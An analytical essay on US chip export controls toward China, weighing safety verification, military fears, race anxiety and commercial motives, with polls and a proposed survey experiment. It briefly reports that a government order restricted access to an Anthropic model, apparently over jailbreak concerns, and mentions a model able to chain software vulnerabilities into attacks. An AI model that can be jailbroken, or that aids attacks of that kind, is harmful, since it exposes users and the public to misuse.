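Feith also listed six bills that senators could take up in June 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on the most capable chips into law, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make them. The other four deal with rented compute, smuggling, distillation, and Chinese equipment in subsidized American chip factories. As Feith describes them, none of the six would make a sale depend on the buyer's safety practices. The smuggling bill, the Chip Security Act, comes closest to requiring verification, since chipmakers would have to add ways to detect diverted chips. Officials could then learn where a chip was, but not how carefully anyone was using it. The Overwatch Act would also make the Commerce Department certify sensitive sales to Congress. Legislators could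 use that step to ask about a buyer's testing, though Feith does not mention such a requirement.

Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American companies first refusal on chips bound for China when supplies were short, according to The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*. It would protect American buyers regardless of how careful Chinese laboratories were about safety.

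Legal texts are limited evidence of motive, because BIS has to justify its controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy. An official who privately worried about accidents would probably still write about weapons. But the government can treat weak safeguards as a national security issue, and it seems to have done so in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, BIS sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model, apparently because of a concern about jailbreaks, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic took the model offline. The jailbreak explanation is uncertain because the order cited only undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

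If that explanation is right, BIS restricted access to an American model because of a reported flaw, but did not restrict the developer's access to chips. This suggests that officials will act on evidence of poor safeguards, but it does not show that they would refuse chips to a laboratory merely because nobody had checked it.

### Reasons advocates give

Just after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he did not see the company as an adversary and that its staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He still wanted to deny them chips because they answered to an authoritarian government.

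He forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If it could not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In a footnote, he said he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science or medicine.

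Well-meaning researchers can still be careless, so Amodei's essay is not quite a case for withholding chips from a laboratory confirmed to be safe. But his argument does not depend on DeepSeek being careless, so he could have published the same essay even if inspectors had spent a year there and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic raised Chinese developers' safety practices in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave a Senate subcommittee four recommendations. Three were to tighten controls on chips, chipmaking machines and remote access, and he justified them by the Communist Party's ambitions and the military value of AI. He discussed safety under the fourth, a set of voluntary standards for "trusted AI". He said leading Chinese laboratories do not commonly publish how they test for misaligned behaviour, if they test for it at all,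 or what they do to stop people misusing their models for biology and hacking. He suggested urging developers to test their models before release and publish the results, but did not use the lack of published safety testing to argue for withholding chips.

By May 2026 Anthropic had made safety part of its case for keeping a lead over China, raising it third, after repression and military power. It warned that a close race would make companies everywhere less careful, and it gave its evidence about Chinese safety practice as part of that argument. When discussing military power, it imagined a Chinese laboratory building a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, which would have made the Communist Party the first to get a system that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic would have had the same worry about a very careful laboratory, since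 the Party could still have demanded the model.

The order in which advocates list their reasons is only a rough guide to how much each one matters to them. A company lobbying Congress may lead with the reason it expects to persuade legislators, though its staff may care more about a later one. What the advocates would accept in exchange for chips is a better guide.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Members would coordinate their rules on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. China could therefore get chips by this route only if it changed how it governs as well as how it tests models.

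Amodei gave verification more prominence in his essays that autumn, but not as a condition for selling chips. In September he called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying that companies were keeping to a slower pace, and said governments should take seriously the difficulty of checking an authoritarian state's compliance. In November he summarised his plan for China as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under this plan, China would still not get the chips, and verification would help democracies decide how far they could slow down.

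Feith warned in his testimony that AI lets governments track and coerce individuals and lets armies target them. As examples of a new kind of warfare, he cited Israel's strikes on Iranian military and nuclear leaders and Ukraine's drone attacks deep inside Russia. He did not discuss how Chinese developers test their models.

The simplest reason for withholding chips is to keep the United States ahead. In November 2025, Trump told *60 Minutes* that the country would not let anybody else have its most advanced chips, The American Conservative reported. Taken literally, that would exclude allies, whose companies are usually easier to check than China's. The wish to stay ahead explains such a policy much better than the difficulty of verifying Chinese developers' safety claims does.

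### What Washington asked for when it sold

When a government loosens a control, what it asks for in return is some evidence of what it cares about. The Trump administration has loosened the chip controls twice. It allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 to China in July 2025, and the following month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.

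BIS added its own conditions on H200 sales in January 2026, but the administration is not known to have asked Chinese laboratories, as part of those conditions, to publish their tests, admit visitors or report accidents. If officials had been worried mainly about unconfirmed safety, they could have started with a modest request, such as a copy of a laboratory's test results.

Officials may have had other reasons not to ask. They might have expected Beijing to refuse, or thought that nobody could check the answers. They might also have judged that older chips added too little risk to require an inspection.

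Officials have also kept safety talks separate from chip sales. Bessent's September 2026 proposal for an alert system, for example, left out export controls. That month, NDTV reported that the administration had held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. The administration's main difficulty was how to restrain China without provoking it into cutting supplies of rare earths.

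There are limits to what Washington will trade, though. Under the November 2025 truce, Beijing suspended some of its rare earth restrictions in exchange for lower tariffs, and the United States announced no concession on its most advanced chips. These bargains show what the government will accept in return for loosening its controls, but it and others may have different reasons for supporting the controls in the first place.

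### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to favour something like the chip controls. In a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, 7 in 10 respondents wanted to prohibit American companies from selling sensitive, high-tech products to China, according to Alabama Public Radio's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). However, 62% opposed significantly reducing trade with China, so many people wanted to keep trading except in sensitive technology. As reported, the question about high-tech sales did not mention AI chips or the safety of AI models.

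Respondents saw the threat from China as more economic than military, by 56% to 29%. Since 70% supported the ban and 56% saw the threat as mainly economic, the two groups must overlap by at least 26% of the sample. A large group may therefore support the ban for reasons that have little to do with the Chinese army, but the overlap alone doesn't show that economic fears were their reason.

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, while 14% disagreed. The poll does not show why respondents wanted a ban, and people might answer differently about chips.

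In response to another question in that poll, half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option resembles a control on a dangerous activity, whoever carries it out. Its support suggests that many voters cared about safety in every country, though the sponsor also had an interest in that finding.

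More recent polls also suggest that safety matters more to Americans than the race with China. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition that highly. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar ranking from a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens.

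These rankings support only limited conclusions, because a person who wants AI to stay under human control may be thinking of American companies and have no view on Chinese ones. She may also want to keep chips from China whether or not its laboratories are careful. People can want both a technological lead and better relations with China. In the 2025 Chicago Council survey, 53% preferred friendly cooperation with China and 44% preferred to limit the growth of its power, but Republicans and Democrats agreed that keeping the American edge in high technology was a top priority. These figures come from *US think tank survey finds majority of Americans say US should undertake* in People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper that had an obvious reason to put the preference for cooperation in its headline.

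None of these polls asked whether people would sell chips to a Chinese company if inspectors had confirmed its safety claims, so they don't show how much the lack of verification affects support for withholding chips. A survey experiment could measure this by randomly varying that detail and comparing the answers, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Whether any lead would be enough

Another possibility is that people support withholding chips because they fear losing to China, and would still fear it however far ahead the United States was. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI development and regulation in China, made this argument in ChinaTalk in December 2026. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be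 far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks that the "but China" objection to regulating AI is more psychological than technical. In her view, people mistake China's resources and ambitions for achievements:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little use without advanced chips to run on it.
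- Famous researchers have returned to China from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China is said to have an advantage in data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries start by training on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

She argues that people who fear losing the race then pick out the evidence that confirms their fear.

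Qian points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or might be winning. This fits her argument that their unease does not depend on the measured lead, but a country can be behind and still be catching up. NDTV reported in September that China had continuously narrowed the gap. Someone who saw a lead shrink from twelve months to six would have reason to worry, even though the United States was still ahead.

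Wanting a larger lead can also be rational. If each month of lead allows an extra month of safety work, a longer lead is always better. The people Qian met would be irrational only if they kept postponing the slowdown however long the lead became. Some advocates have named a figure, as Anthropic did with 12 to 24 months. But when Amodei called for a lead "as large as possible", he did not say how large would be enough.

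Americans were less likely in 2025 than in 2023 to call China's development as a world power a critical threat, according to the Chicago Council survey, even though Chinese AI was improving and DeepSeek had alarmed investors in January 2025. The drop supports Qian's claim that perceptions don't follow capabilities, but it also shows that unease can fade, which doesn't quite fit the idea of a permanent anxiety. This evidence is indirect, because the question was about China's power in general and Qian was describing people who work on policy in Washington.

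A better test would be for advocates to write down now how large a lead would be enough for them to support slowing down, and who should measure it. If the United States reached that lead and advocates asked for a larger one without any new reason, Qian would look right.

If she is right, confirming that Chinese laboratories are careful would do little to change support for withholding chips, since a careful rival can still win. However, part of the anxiety she describes comes from missing evidence about what Chinese developers can do. People ask whether benchmarks capture everything and whether China has some secret advantage. Inspectors could settle some of these doubts just by counting chips.

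### The commercial motive

Critics of Anthropic suspect it has a simpler, commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions critics who accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition. Newsmax's opinion article *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) explains how chip controls could benefit a few large American AI companies. If foreigners can't buy American chips, these companies face less competition for them and can get more, perhaps at lower prices.

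Anthropic probably gains more from a weaker competitor than from slightly cheaper chips. Chinese developers often offer models nearly as capable as American ones at a fraction of the cost, and NDTV reported that they were threatening to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has the same interest and took a similar position in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House that export controls protect America's lead in AI.

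Anthropic replies that its policy on China costs it money. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China, and Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. Giving up revenue is harder to fake than a statement, but Chhabra did not say how much Anthropic gave up. The policy also makes it harder for Chinese developers to distil Anthropic's models, which benefits the company.

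Amodei's proposals for American law are stronger evidence in his favour, because the compulsory tests and blocking powers he called for in June 2026 would apply to Anthropic too. Even so, a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value because a reader can find weaknesses in the proposal without questioning his motives.

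Companies that want to sell chips also have a commercial interest. The American Conservative observed that Nvidia could become considerably richer with full access to the Chinese market. It added that the government lifted its restrictions on the H20 shortly after Huang paid for a dinner with Trump, though the timing doesn't prove the dinner had any effect.

Commercial interest predicts what Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia say about chip sales. That makes their statements weaker evidence about the policy, but it does not show that any of them is insincere. Somebody who sincerely feared Chinese power might well choose to work for a company that would benefit from controls. To learn whether commercial interest drives a company's support for controls, one would need to see what it said when controls would hurt its business, for example if Anthropic earned most of its money from customers in China.

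Commercial interest does not explain the public's support well. Seven in 10 Americans want to ban sales of sensitive technology, and few of them can expect to profit from a ban. However, some may hope it will protect American jobs, and companies' arguments may have influenced others.

### An experiment to separate the reasons

A survey experiment could measure all four drivers without relying on the reasons people give. Each respondent would play the official and decide whether to approve a Chinese laboratory's application for 10,000 H200s. The researchers would randomly vary three details:

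| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Safety | Nobody has inspected the laboratory; inspectors found it careful; inspectors found it careless |
| Chinese power | The Chinese army could use the resulting model; the chips would stay in a Malaysian data centre whose owner could block military use |
| Competition | The laboratory competes with American AI companies; it does not |

The application would have twelve versions. The drop in refusals from the uninspected laboratory to the careful one would measure the effect of confirming safety. Differences between the other versions would measure how much fear of the army and concern for American companies contribute to refusals. The researchers could also compare combinations to find people who have two reasons to refuse, either of which is enough. These people would approve the sale only if the laboratory was careful and the army could not use the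 model.

To separate a dislike of not knowing from assumptions about poor practice, the researchers would ask respondents how likely the uninspected laboratory was to be careful. Suppose 55% would refuse chips to the careful laboratory and 80% to the careless one, and respondents on average give the uninspected one a 40% chance of being careful. If only those odds mattered, about 70% should refuse it chips (40% of 55 plus 60% of 80). If 76% refused, the extra six points would suggest a dislike of not knowing. The calculation is approximate because a person with a fixed limit on acceptable risk switches from yes to no all at once.

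The experiment would need about 4,200 respondents, or 1,400 for each version of the safety detail, to reliably detect a five-point fall in refusals. With 1,040 respondents, as in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about ten points.

Ordinary voters don't decide licence applications, so the researchers should also recruit congressional staff and former export officials. These groups are much smaller, but each person could judge several applications. Testing for commercial interest also requires separate samples, because most voters' responses to the competition detail would reflect concern for American companies rather than a wish to make money. The researchers could give the same applications to employees of AI developers, employees of chipmakers and people with no stake in either industry. If commercial interest matters, AI developers' employees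 should refuse more often than the others when the laboratory is a competitor, and chipmakers' employees should refuse less often in general.

Another group of respondents would read about selling chips to an uninspected laboratory in an allied country. If they approved that sale much more often, the missing inspection could not be the whole reason people refused to sell to the Chinese laboratory. The researchers would then have to ask whether respondents thought allied laboratories were more careful or just feared allied governments less.

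Finally, the researchers would need to ask whether respondents believed what they had read about the inspection. Some might assume that Chinese officials had staged it, so a small fall in refusals could mean either that respondents did not care about the laboratory's safety or that they did not trust the inspectors.
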